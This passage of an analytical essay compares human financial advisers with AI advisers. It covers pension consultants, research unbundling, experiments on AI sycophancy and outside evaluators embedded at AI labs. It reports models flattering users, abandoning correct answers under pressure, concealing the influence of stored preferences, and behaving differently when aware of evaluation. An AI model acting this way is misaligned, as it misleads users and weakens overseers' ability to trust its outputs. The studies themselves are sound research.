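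A third possibility is that trustees would choose differently if they had better information. The CMA found that many of them had difficulty judging their consultant's quality and rarely tested it. According to a working paper from the same investigation, 27% of schemes had recently switched consultant and 41% had either switched or invited rival bids. No firm had more than 20% of the market, and switching costs very little at the outset, so neither lack of choice nor cost explains why there was so little switching or tendering. MoneyAge's *CMA’s final report finds schemes must run competitive tender* reports that firms of "below average" quality had higher market shares, as one might expect if buyers can't tell the difference.

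Finally, the studies of recommended funds test only how well consultants choose managers, which leaves out much of what they do. Consultants also help match investments to the pensions a scheme has promised, check that managers are sound and help trustees meet their legal duties. In a 2011 survey that Jenkinson and colleagues cite, 27% of clients said consultants added most value by choosing managers, and another 27% said by dividing money among types of investment.

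The lack of feedback seems the best supported of the four explanations, because Cookson and colleagues show directly that clients could not have checked what they were told. It also contributes to the others, because consultants would find it harder to sell reassurance and protection from blame if trustees could see that one consultant's recommendations did better than another's.

The CMA was more concerned about fiduciary management. *Serving UK pension schemes better* (2018) found that consultants steered clients towards their own fiduciary service and that half of the schemes using such a service bought it from their existing consultant. Direct payment had not removed the conflict of interest, because fiduciary management was more profitable for consultants than advice.

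The CMA required trustees to invite competing bids for most fiduciary contracts and to set objectives for judging their consultant. Consultants had to meet minimum standards when reporting the performance of funds they recommended. According to the case page for the CMA's *Investment consultants market investigation*, trustees' duties moved into pension regulations in October 2022, while providers' duties remain in the CMA's order. There is little good evidence on the results. A sponsored article, Professional Pensions' *'Significant' number of trustees still hiring incumbent managers despite CMA deadline*, reports that fees fell by an average of about 25% after successful rebidding, but that many trustees rehired their existing consultant.

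These studies provide little evidence on whether consultants cater to their clients. Research cited in the CMA's working paper indicates that many trustees rarely disagree with their advisers, although many consultants said clients challenged them regularly. A consultant with deferential clients would have little need to cater to them and could probably contradict them safely. But none of these studies had trustees voice a mistaken opinion to a consultant and recorded the response, as the audits of retail advisers did with clients.

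### Research paid for through trading

Fund managers buy research from analysts at banks and brokers, who forecast companies' earnings and recommend which shares to buy or sell. Before 2018, most European managers paid for this research through the charges on their trades. Suppose a manager traded £100 million of shares at a charge of 0.10%, when carrying out the trades alone would have cost 0.04%. The broker received £100,000, of which £60,000 was for research. The manager chose the research, but the money came out of the fund, so the manager's clients paid for it.

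MiFID II, the European rules that led the Spanish firm to change its advisers' pay, also unbundled research. From January 2018, fund managers had to pay for research separately, either out of their own profits or by charging clients through a special account with a budget set in advance. In *Implementing MiFID II* (2019), the FCA found that most of the British managers it reviewed paid out of their own profits. Their research budgets had fallen by 20% to 30%, yet most said they could still get the research they needed. The FCA estimated that investors in British-managed share portfolios saved about £70 million in the first half of 2018.

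Prices varied widely. Press reports at the time put JPMorgan's basic package, which let a client read its reports, at about $10,000 a year, and Barclays' top package, with access to analysts, at up to £350,000. Once a bank has written a report, it costs almost nothing to let another client read it, so competition between banks can push the price very low even when clients value the report. Independent research firms, which have no trading business to rely on, complained that they could not match such prices.

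### Fewer analysts and better forecasts

The two best-known academic studies compare European companies with companies outside Europe before and after the change. Guo and Mota (2021), in *Should Information Be Sold Separately?*, find that fewer analysts covered European companies afterwards, especially large ones. Forecasts became more accurate, partly because less accurate analysts were more likely to stop covering companies. Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of MiFID II on sell-side analysts, buy-side analysts, and firms*, also find fewer analysts and more accurate forecasts. They find that share prices reacted more strongly to the remaining analysts' recommendations and that investment managers did more of their own research.

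Fang and colleagues find larger losses of analyst coverage among companies that mattered less to the brokers. This seems to conflict with Guo and Mota's result, but both could be true, because a very large company may have thirty analysts, some of whom have little to gain by following it. *MiFID II Unbundling and Sell-Side Analyst Research* (Lang, Pinto and Sul, 2024) likewise finds that coverage fell most at large, established companies that already had many analysts.

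The fall in coverage is less certain than these three studies suggest. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, followed about 8,000 companies in *MiFID II research unbundling – first evidence* (2020) and found no significant decline. Banks had also been cutting research for years before 2018. Comparing Europe with other regions helps separate the rule's effect from that trend, but imperfectly, because some international managers began paying separately for research everywhere.

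Better forecasts from individual analysts do not necessarily leave investors better informed. Suppose ten analysts each forecast a company's profit with a typical error of 10%, and their errors are independent. The average of their forecasts then has a typical error of 10/√10, or about 3.2%. If the four weakest leave and the other six have a typical error of 9%, the individual forecasts are more accurate, but the typical error of their average rises to 9/√6, or about 3.7%. In practice, analysts often make the same mistakes, so extra forecasts help less than in this example.

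### What managers stopped buying

The simplest explanation for these results is that managers stopped buying research they had never valued much. When clients paid, a manager had reason to accept any report worth reading, whatever it cost. Once managers had to pay, they had good reason to cancel a £60,000 package that was worth only £15,000 to them. This would explain why managers said they could do without the lost research, why duplicated coverage of large companies went first, and why weaker analysts were more likely to leave. Retail clients also bought less of some kinds of advice when its price became visible, but fund managers were much better placed to judge what they were giving up.

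However, a manager who pays for research may buy too little, because most of the benefit goes to the fund's investors. If the £60,000 package raised the return on a £500 million fund by 0.02%, investors would gain £100,000 a year, so the research would be worth buying. But a manager who charges 0.5% of assets would earn only £500 on that gain in the first year. The better record might attract new clients, but 0.02% is too small for anyone to notice. Most managers began paying for research themselves in 2018. Until then, they had used their investors' money, which gave them reason to buy too much.

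Research is also partly a public good, since people who don't pay for it can still benefit. When informed managers trade, share prices move closer to what the companies are worth, so later traders get fairer prices and companies may find it easier to raise money. Suppose it costs £60,000 a year to cover a small company, and the research is worth £4,000 to each of twenty managers, or £80,000 in all. If seven of them sensibly decide to rely on what they can learn from prices and other people, the remaining thirteen will pay at most £52,000, and the broker will drop the company even though the research is worth more than it costs.

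Fang and colleagues found some evidence that European shares became harder to trade after the rule, which would suggest that some of the lost research was useful. But the loss of analysts was concentrated among large companies, where having one fewer out of thirty probably makes little difference to the share price. So for large companies, the evidence fits fairly well with the idea that managers dropped research they didn't want. For small companies, it is much harder to tell whether managers didn't want the research or just didn't want to pay for it alone.

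Accurate research need not be candid either. Bank analysts have long been reluctant to recommend selling, partly because their employers want business from the companies the analysts cover. Unbundling did not remove that conflict. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, show that professional investors adjust for it. They used the size of American share trades to tell large investors from small ones, and found that large investors did nothing after a "buy" recommendation and sold after a "hold", while small investors took both recommendations literally.

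Large investors are therefore much like the wary clients in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, but their wariness may also reduce the reward for candour. If experienced readers take "hold" to mean "sell", they can partly infer an analyst's true view even when the analyst never states it, and an analyst who does think investors should hold the shares may be misunderstood.

### The return of joint payment

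Lawmakers soon began to reverse the rule, mainly out of concern for smaller companies. In 2021, the EU agreed to let managers pay for trading and research together again if the research covered companies worth less than €1 billion. Britain made a similar exception for companies worth less than £200 million. Few managers seem to have used either exception, perhaps because running separate payment systems for small and large companies is awkward.

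In 2023, a review for the British government by the lawyer Rachel Kent recommended giving managers more ways to pay for research. One reason was access to American research, which brokers there usually sell together with trading. Since August 2024, the FCA has allowed joint payments for research on companies of any size. Managers must set a budget, track what the research costs, divide the cost fairly among clients and disclose it. The FCA extended the option to managers of pooled funds in May 2025. The EU removed its €1 billion limit in the Listing Act, which member states had until June 2026 to put into effect.

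The new arrangements are less hidden than those before 2018, and managers can still pay from their own profits. If research budgets now recover, that won't show that managers were wrong to cut them, because joint payment shifts the cost back to their clients. Large pension funds can often negotiate with their managers, so whether they agree to pay would be more informative.

The EU law also provides for a code of conduct for research that companies commission about themselves. Investors can read this research for free, and it may be the only kind available on a very small company. But the company is paying the analyst, so the investor faces much the same problem as a saver whose adviser earns a commission.

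### Professional buyers at the four steps

Professional buyers seek advice, but like retail clients, they may ask about the less important decision. Trustees who ask which active manager to hire have already decided to pay for active management. Consultants also advise on whether to use active management, but they stand to earn less if they recommend an index fund.

Fund managers seem to be better than trustees at recognising good advice, perhaps more because of feedback than intelligence. A company reports its profits within months of an analyst's forecast, so a manager can see who was right. Trustees may need ten years to learn whether a fund recommendation was good, and until the CMA's reforms, consultants could largely choose how to present their record. Powerful people who use AI advisers may face the same difficulty if the results of their decisions are slow or ambiguous.

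Pension trustees and asset managers will openly pay large sums for advice, which most retail clients are reluctant to do. But trustees spend the pension scheme's money, and managers cut their research budgets when most of them began paying for research with their own money. Their willingness to pay therefore depends on who bears the cost, as well as on what they think the advice is worth.

Trustees follow consultants so readily that a change in recommendations can move hundreds of millions of dollars within a year. Managers are more selective and sometimes do the opposite of what an analyst's words suggest. Trustees are probably more receptive to an unwelcome message, but they are also less able than managers to tell good advice from bad.

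## Experiments on whether people choose AI that disagrees with them

To test how clients react to contradiction, researchers have had to hire actors or send people to advisers in disguise. AI makes this easier because researchers can instruct the same model to agree with one person and challenge the next. In these experiments, most people preferred an AI that agreed with them to one that challenged them, but they did not want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already offer. The experiments mainly test whether people recognise candid advice and would come back for it, and none of them charged for the advice.

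### How training can reward agreement

An AI model is sycophantic if it puts pleasing its user ahead of accuracy. It might accept a false claim, praise weak work, or abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. Sycophancy is much like catering by a human adviser, though the model's developer may not have intended it.

Training can produce sycophancy because it relies partly on what people like. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices and score answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

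Suppose a user wrongly believes that last year's best fund will probably win again, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees. In the standard formula, the agreeing answer's score is higher by

ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

A chatbot trained only to maximise this score would agree every time, not 60% of the time. Developers usually limit how much training can change the model and also use other kinds of feedback, but a mild preference among raters can still give it a strong tendency to agree. Raters who can't check an answer are much like the boss in Prendergast's model, who can reward a worker only for agreeing.

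*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that people can rate answers that agree with them more highly even when those answers are no more truthful. It is unclear how much of today's sycophancy comes from this preference, but sycophancy is common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that all 54 widely available models it tested gave users more arguments for the choice they were leaning towards than against it.

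### Talking to an AI about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers told the AI to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeing AI rated its answers 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They also trusted it more, were surer that they had been right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

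This is limited evidence about candid advice, because the critical AI treated the user as wrong whatever the facts. Another experiment, with 804 people, is more relevant. Participants read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault, and imagined themselves as the writer. The critical AI gave the same verdict as the Reddit users, so its disagreement had some basis. Participants still preferred the agreeing AI by similar margins, although they were reacting to a single message about someone else's quarrel. The published version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), includes a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

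People who had talked to the agreeing AI described it as objective or fair about as often as those who had talked to the critical one. They failed to recognize its bias, like the European savers who thought a provider's own staff gave independent advice.

### Choosing between three AIs

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans each discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled AIs. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. After three turns with each, participants chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

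Participants chose the agreeing AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that they chose the other two about 25% and 20% of the time, so at least about a fifth chose the challenging AI. A company selling candid advice would not need a majority, and a fifth of all chatbot users would be a very large market if they were willing to pay.

People who chose the agreeing AI were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. Many people may therefore have chosen an AI for how pleasant it was to talk to, which matters more in a conversation about a friendship than in one about a pension.

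Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some used no AI, and the rest talked every other day to one of the three kinds of AI, mostly about questionable plans such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those with the agreeing AI found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. However, people with the challenging AI were about as likely to complete all twelve sessions. The researchers paid participants to finish, so this doesn't show that anyone would return by choice.

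### Does more agreement please people more?

Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic version. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how to divide money between a savings account and a share fund. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, for most decisions, discussed the choice with an AI for about three minutes. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. The share rose to 77% for the sycophantic version, which the researchers had told to help users feel confident in their leaning.

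If anything, people liked the more sycophantic version less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later conversation, though this difference could be due to chance. Using a newer model instead of an older one raised demand by 5.6 percentage points.

The ordinary chatbot also improved people's decisions, even though it was sycophantic. It brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it made answers more accurate on questions that had a correct one. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push people further apart. An AI can evidently flatter a client and still mention a good argument against the technology fund. With the more sycophantic version, though,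 the movement away from people's first leanings mostly disappeared.

Naveed and Fain used instructions to make a model more or less agreeable than usual. They told one version to put accuracy first, another to be fairly agreeable and a third to be very agreeable, and gave a fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the one with no special instructions and 9% for the very agreeable one.

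The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary one averaged 4.41 and 4.26. Neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. Another 198 people used the AIs for feedback on emails they had written. Those with the accuracy-first version added more words when they revised, but their final emails were no better or worse than the other participants'.

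The researchers measured accuracy on other questions, so these participants did not knowingly reject it. Some may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone. Tone matters to some users. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants called a challenging chatbot "snarky" and "rude". But one objected that they "did not need a lesson on spending", and a politer tone might not have prevented that complaint.

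The results of these four studies look less contradictory when we compare what each one offered people.

| Study | Less agreeable AI | More agreeable AI | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Treats the user as being in the wrong | Treats the user as being in the right | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, or looks for flaws | Supports the user's views | More agreeable |
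| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Ordinary chatbot | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary chatbot | Two agreeable versions | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | Bolsters the user's confidence | Less agreeable, slightly |

Users' approval of a chatbot seems to rise as it agrees with them more, but levels off once it agrees about as much as an ordinary chatbot does. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to the amount of agreement users like. If so, competition will not necessarily make chatbots more flattering, but a company that made its chatbot much more candid might still lose users.

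The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Cheng and Ibrahim and their colleagues asked about personal problems, where people may want sympathy, while many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had a correct answer or money at stake. No study varied both the subject and the full range of agreement, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from each.

### Popular advice that changed little

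In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. About 150 of the 572 participants acted as advisers.

People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by nearly one standard deviation on each measure. The AI was also more sycophantic, affirming the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

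These participants rated the advice highly but chose much as they would have without it. Schoar and Sun's participants were swayed by unwelcome advice even though they marked it down, so in both cases ratings were a poor guide to how much the advice influenced people. Agreement may not explain the high ratings, since the AI also wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers. The experiment also can't show how people respond to an AI that challenges them, because the AI never openly challenged anyone's plan.

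The AI appears to have catered to users when it suggested amounts. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it advised users, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An adviser can reasonably defer to the user here because how much to give is partly a matter of taste, but deferring would be harder to defend if the user were about to put their savings into a technology fund.

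### AI as a financial adviser

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues recruited 64 people at a university to play investors with particular needs. Each participant discussed four shares with an AI adviser and then ranked the shares. The researchers compared each ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores, using a correlation that runs from −1 (the opposite order) to 1 (the same order).

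Half the participants tried two AI advisers, one extroverted and one conscientious, and the researchers could use the results of 31 of them. The extroverted adviser emphasized each share's attractions and tended to leave out serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced view and sounded less certain. Participants' rankings of the shares had a correlation of 0.12 with the expert's after they talked to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after they talked to the conscientious one. Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser in future, rating their willingness at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9 for the conscientious one.

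With so few participants, the difference in ranking quality is uncertain. The AI was also a small model from 2024, and participants were not investing their own money. The extroverted adviser was enthusiastic about the shares but not particularly about the client's opinions, so it was more like a cheerful salesperson than a yes-man. Even so, users of a real service could also mistake confidence for good advice.

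The other half of the participants compared an adviser that used information about the client's needs with one that did not. The adviser that used this information led to better rankings on average (a correlation of 0.31 against 0.11), but participants rated the two about equally on six of seven questions. When the adviser had misunderstood the client, the correlation fell to −0.23, worse than ranking the shares at random.

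More capable models can also rely too heavily on what clients say about themselves. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a menu of 20 products. They then fitted simpler statistical models to find out which facts about a client best predicted the advice. If fact j carries a share sⱼ of the predictive weight, the concentration of the advice is

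Σ sⱼ².

The measure would be 0.1 if ten facts mattered equally and 1 if a single fact decided the outcome. It was 0.78 for the amount GPT-4o put into shares, about what it would be if one fact carried 88% of the weight. That fact was mostly the client's stated risk tolerance. In most of the models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the largest of the newer models, spread the weight more evenly.

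Two clients typically had about 40% to 55% of their money in the same products, so the advice did vary between clients. But relying on what clients say about risk has the same weakness as a robo-adviser's questionnaire. A candid adviser would ask whether the client's age, income and plans support what the client says. When the models could search the web, they spread each client's money more widely, but three of the four gave different clients more similar portfolios.

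In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models give in to users. They gave eight models questions about company accounts, then either disputed the answer or supplied information about the user's preferences that pointed to a wrong one. GPT-5.2 got 87% of one set of questions right and did no worse when a user disputed its answers, but its score fell to 49% with the misleading preferences. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 83% to 71% when a user disputed its answers, and to 24% with the preferences. On this set, the models acknowledged the influence of the preferences in only 23% to 49% of cases.

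Not every model followed this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 was unaffected by the preferences on a second, harder set of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave way when a user proposed a different answer. The researchers, who work for the AI company Writer, wrote the preferences to conflict with the right answers, so the drops in accuracy do not measure how often preferences cause errors in ordinary use. Using a second model to filter out some of the misleading information restored part of the lost accuracy.

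These results suggest that arguing with an AI adviser may harm a client less than a stored note saying that the client loves technology shares. The client can see the argument, but if the note changes the advice and the AI doesn't say so, the client may mistake the answer for an independent opinion.

### Ratings, choices and prices

Cheng, Naveed, Takayanagi and their colleagues asked people to rate AIs or say whether they would use them again. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to choose between AIs, but the choice cost nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann went a little further by putting one choice of chatbot into effect for 1% of participants. Maier and colleagues offered real money, but participants decided how much to give to charity, not how much to pay for advice.

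Charging for the AI could change the results. People who enjoy an AI that agrees with them when it is free might not pay for it, since they can get agreement from almost any chatbot. Others might pay for an AI that challenges them before a large decision, even if they usually prefer one that agrees.

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a planned experiment in which 800 Americans would rate AI answers that agreed or disagreed with their own and were either right or wrong. Half would learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards, which should help separate people who like agreement for its own sake from those who mistake it for accuracy. The researchers also planned to measure how much participants would pay for an AI that matched their ratings. The May 2026 registration contains no results.

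Even that figure would not measure what people would pay for candid advice, because an AI matched to the ratings of someone who likes agreement would agree with them more. A more direct test would offer the same people an AI that agrees with them and one that challenges them, at various prices, and have them use the one they bought for a decision about their own money.

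## How far retail clients resemble powerful users of AI advice

Participants in these experiments mostly discussed quarrels, emails or small sums of money. People who propose AI advisers for important decisions have heads of government, chief executives and AI laboratories in mind. These users differ from household savers in ways that help candid advice at some of the four steps and hurt it at others.

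### Proposals and doubts

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) for speeding up the AI applications, such as forecasting tools, that would do most to reduce catastrophic risks. They don't assume people will use these tools, so they suggest building good interfaces in advance, making sure people are eager for them, and winning over whoever allocates computing power. Writing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Qureshi argues similarly in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025) that tools for clear thinking should arrive early, because AI may force people to make higher-stakes decisions in less time.

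Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* sketches possible products, including "scenario planning on tap". A reader with scenario planning experience objected that it is unclear how often people read the finished scenarios. The reader thought most of the value comes from gathering the relevant people in a room to think about the future, and an AI would remove that step. Thomson Reuters suggests that AI may advise executives best when it tells them what they don't want to hear, but says most executives still use it to draft emails or summarise meetings.

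*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* questions whether AIs should be made "wise" and suggests not building such AIs yet. One of its examples of intuition is a doctor who knows that a patient is in danger without knowing why. A head of government could not check advice based on such intuition and would have to trust it or ignore it.

The retail evidence somewhat supports the doubt that leaders will adopt these tools. Only 5% of the German brokerage's customers accepted free advice, and most of those who did ignored it. But savers' behavior may not predict how leaders will behave.

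### Eight differences

Larger stakes should make powerful users more willing to pay. If a takeover has a 20% chance of losing a company $1 billion, an adviser who lowers that chance to 19% is worth $10 million. The adviser's fee is then hardly an obstacle, but the chief executive still has to recognise which adviser lowers the risk. Pension funds could not tell which of their consultants was better, even with billions at stake.

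In Schoar and Sun's experiment, knowledge helped people tell good advice from bad, but overconfident people were less open to advice. A head of government may know no more than a saver about pandemics or new weapons, and years in charge may have made them more confident. This is a guess, because the experiment did not recruit people in power.

Leaders usually get worse feedback on advice than retail clients do. A saver can eventually compare a technology fund with an index fund, but a government that avoids a war never learns how that war would have gone. Leaders also make few decisions of the same kind. Suppose a candid adviser is right on 70% of decisions and a flattering one on 55%. After ten decisions each, the candid adviser has the better record only 68% of the time. With such a short record, the leader has to judge the advice by how sensible it sounds, which favours the flatterer.

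An organisation can avoid part of this problem with an AI adviser by testing it on past cases. If the organisation gives both advisers in the example 200 old decisions, the candid one will almost certainly do better. The cases must not have been in the model's training data, or it may just reproduce what happened. Past records also don't show what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

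An organisation can test whether an adviser caters to its leader without knowing how the advice turns out. It can ask the same question many times, change only the opinion that the leader voices, and see whether the recommendation changes. Anagol and colleagues had to train auditors to do this with insurance agents. A government could do it with an AI in an afternoon, which is probably the best reason to expect powerful users to recognise candid advice more easily than savers do. The result may not carry over perfectly to real decisions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, mentions earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation affects how they behave.

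Savers and leaders can both get a second opinion from another AI for almost nothing. This should encourage candour, because flattery is easier to spot when another adviser disagrees. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatbots generally favour whatever the user is already leaning towards, so a second model may repeat the first one's flattery unless the user asks without revealing their leaning. Leaders can also afford human experts, though secrecy limits whom they can ask.

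Secrecy affects the AI adviser too. A chief executive may not want to type confidential plans into another company's system, and an adviser who lacks the main facts has little basis for objecting to a plan. But a leader can accept an AI's objection in private without losing face. An organisation that runs the model on its own computers could keep most of that benefit with less risk of exposing its plans.

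Savers pay for advice, make the decision and bear the consequences. In a company, the chief executive decides, but the shareholders pay for the advice and bear most of the losses. That makes the fee easier to approve, as it was for fund managers who bought research with their investors' money. It may also make candid advice harder to accept, because the executive may personally want a takeover that is bad for the company. An executive who also chooses the adviser can replace one who objects.

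Competition matters little to a saver, whose index fund gets no worse when a neighbour buys a technology fund, but an AI laboratory that delays a release to investigate a warning may lose customers. Suppose a review has a 10% chance of catching a $1 billion mistake, and each week of delay costs $50 million. The review is worth $100 million on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than two weeks. If a rival doubles the cost of delay, that limit falls to one week. This pressure favours an AI adviser that needs only an hour, but it counts against any adviser whose candid advice is to wait, because following that advice now costs more.

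### What an AI provider earns by agreeing

An AI company need not take a commission on what its model recommends. The way the company makes money determines how many of the three reasons for uncandid advice still apply.

A provider that charges a subscription still has an incentive to cater to its customers. Its fee doesn't depend on which answer it gives, but it loses the whole fee when a customer leaves. Suppose an AI adviser costs $200 a month and 3% of customers cancel each month. The average customer stays about 33 months and pays about $6,700. If candour raises cancellations to 4%, the average customer stays 25 months and pays $5,000. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the provider would have to charge about $267 a month to make up the difference, so a candid product is viable only if enough customers will pay a third more for it.

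Charging by usage, like charging by the hour, rewards long conversations whether or not they help. Advertising would bring back something close to a commission, since a fund company could pay to appear beside an answer about technology shares.

Powerful users face another conflict of interest, which no fee structure removes. A head of government may ask an AI whether to regulate AI companies, and a chief executive may ask whether to replace staff with AI. The model's maker could gain or lose a lot from either decision. The answers may be fair, but the user would struggle to confirm that.

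An AI can also be wrong when nobody gains from the error, like the Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves. If several governments use the same model, they may all receive the same mistaken advice. Its developer could correct the mistake for all of them at once, whereas human advisers' beliefs barely change over a career.

### Other people who might pay

Even if leaders won't buy candid advice for themselves, someone else might buy it for them.

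| Who pays | Why they might want candour | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation, on its leader's behalf | It bears the cost of the leader's mistakes | The leader can ignore the adviser or cancel the contract |
| The board | It supervises the chief executive | It may see only what managers show it |
| An insurer | It pays some of the claims when executives make mistakes | It cares only about insured losses and may want too much caution |
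| A regulator | It protects people outside the organisation | Leaders may hide things from an adviser who reports to a regulator |
| A charity | It can pay for benefits to the public | Leaders may not use a free service |
| The maker of a general AI product | It can spread the cost over all its users | Users may move to a more agreeable rival |

Boards look promising because the person the advice contradicts doesn't pay for it. A regulator could also make advice compulsory without funding it, as British law does for pension trustees, but that wouldn't help anyone recognise good advice.

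Insurers have less to offer. If a company pays $2 million a year to insure its directors against claims, and an AI adviser would reduce those claims by 5%, the insurer can afford a discount of about $100,000 at most. That would pay for the software but wouldn't make anyone listen to its advice. The German offer of free advice suggests that charities would also struggle to get people to listen.

A provider that builds candour into a general product doesn't need users to choose candour. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not mind the less sycophantic of two chatbots, and cared more about having a newer model. A company with a clearly better model could probably make it somewhat more candid without losing many users. It would have less room to do so if a rival's model were just as good.

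### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded with a similar promise, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team had begun work from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

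METR soon disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document stated that the true figure was plausibly above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

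METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The public therefore could not check most of the reasoning, though the evaluators were free to disclose the redactions.

Anthropic does not pay for this criticism. METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models. Anthropic does pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better,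 but says neither exists yet.

An evaluator who takes no money may still want to be invited back. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's public disagreement is evidence that it doesn't simply cater to Anthropic, but readers can't tell whether METR would have been harsher without those ties.

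In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the research nonprofit Transluce, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves its staff and can request redactions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

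Another of the four, Apollo Research, is already in dispute with OpenAI over access. Its head of research said that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

These arrangements are mostly for assessment rather than advice. An assessor tells outsiders whether a company's claims are accurate, while an adviser helps the company decide what to do. A company can gain public trust by admitting assessors even if it never changes its plans, but it gains little from a candid adviser unless it listens. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

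Goodfire is the closest of the four to an adviser. It analyses the inner workings of AI models and reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. This suggests that AI laboratories will pay a lot for outside expertise, but they may want it to improve their models rather than to challenge their plans.

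AI labs probably accept some kinds of criticism more easily than others. OpenAI recently worked with METR on a stress test of its monitoring and has preliminarily agreed to another, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. Such a test can help a company do something it presumably already wants to do, much as a coach holds a client to the client's own plan. OpenAI would find it harder to accept advice not to train its next model.
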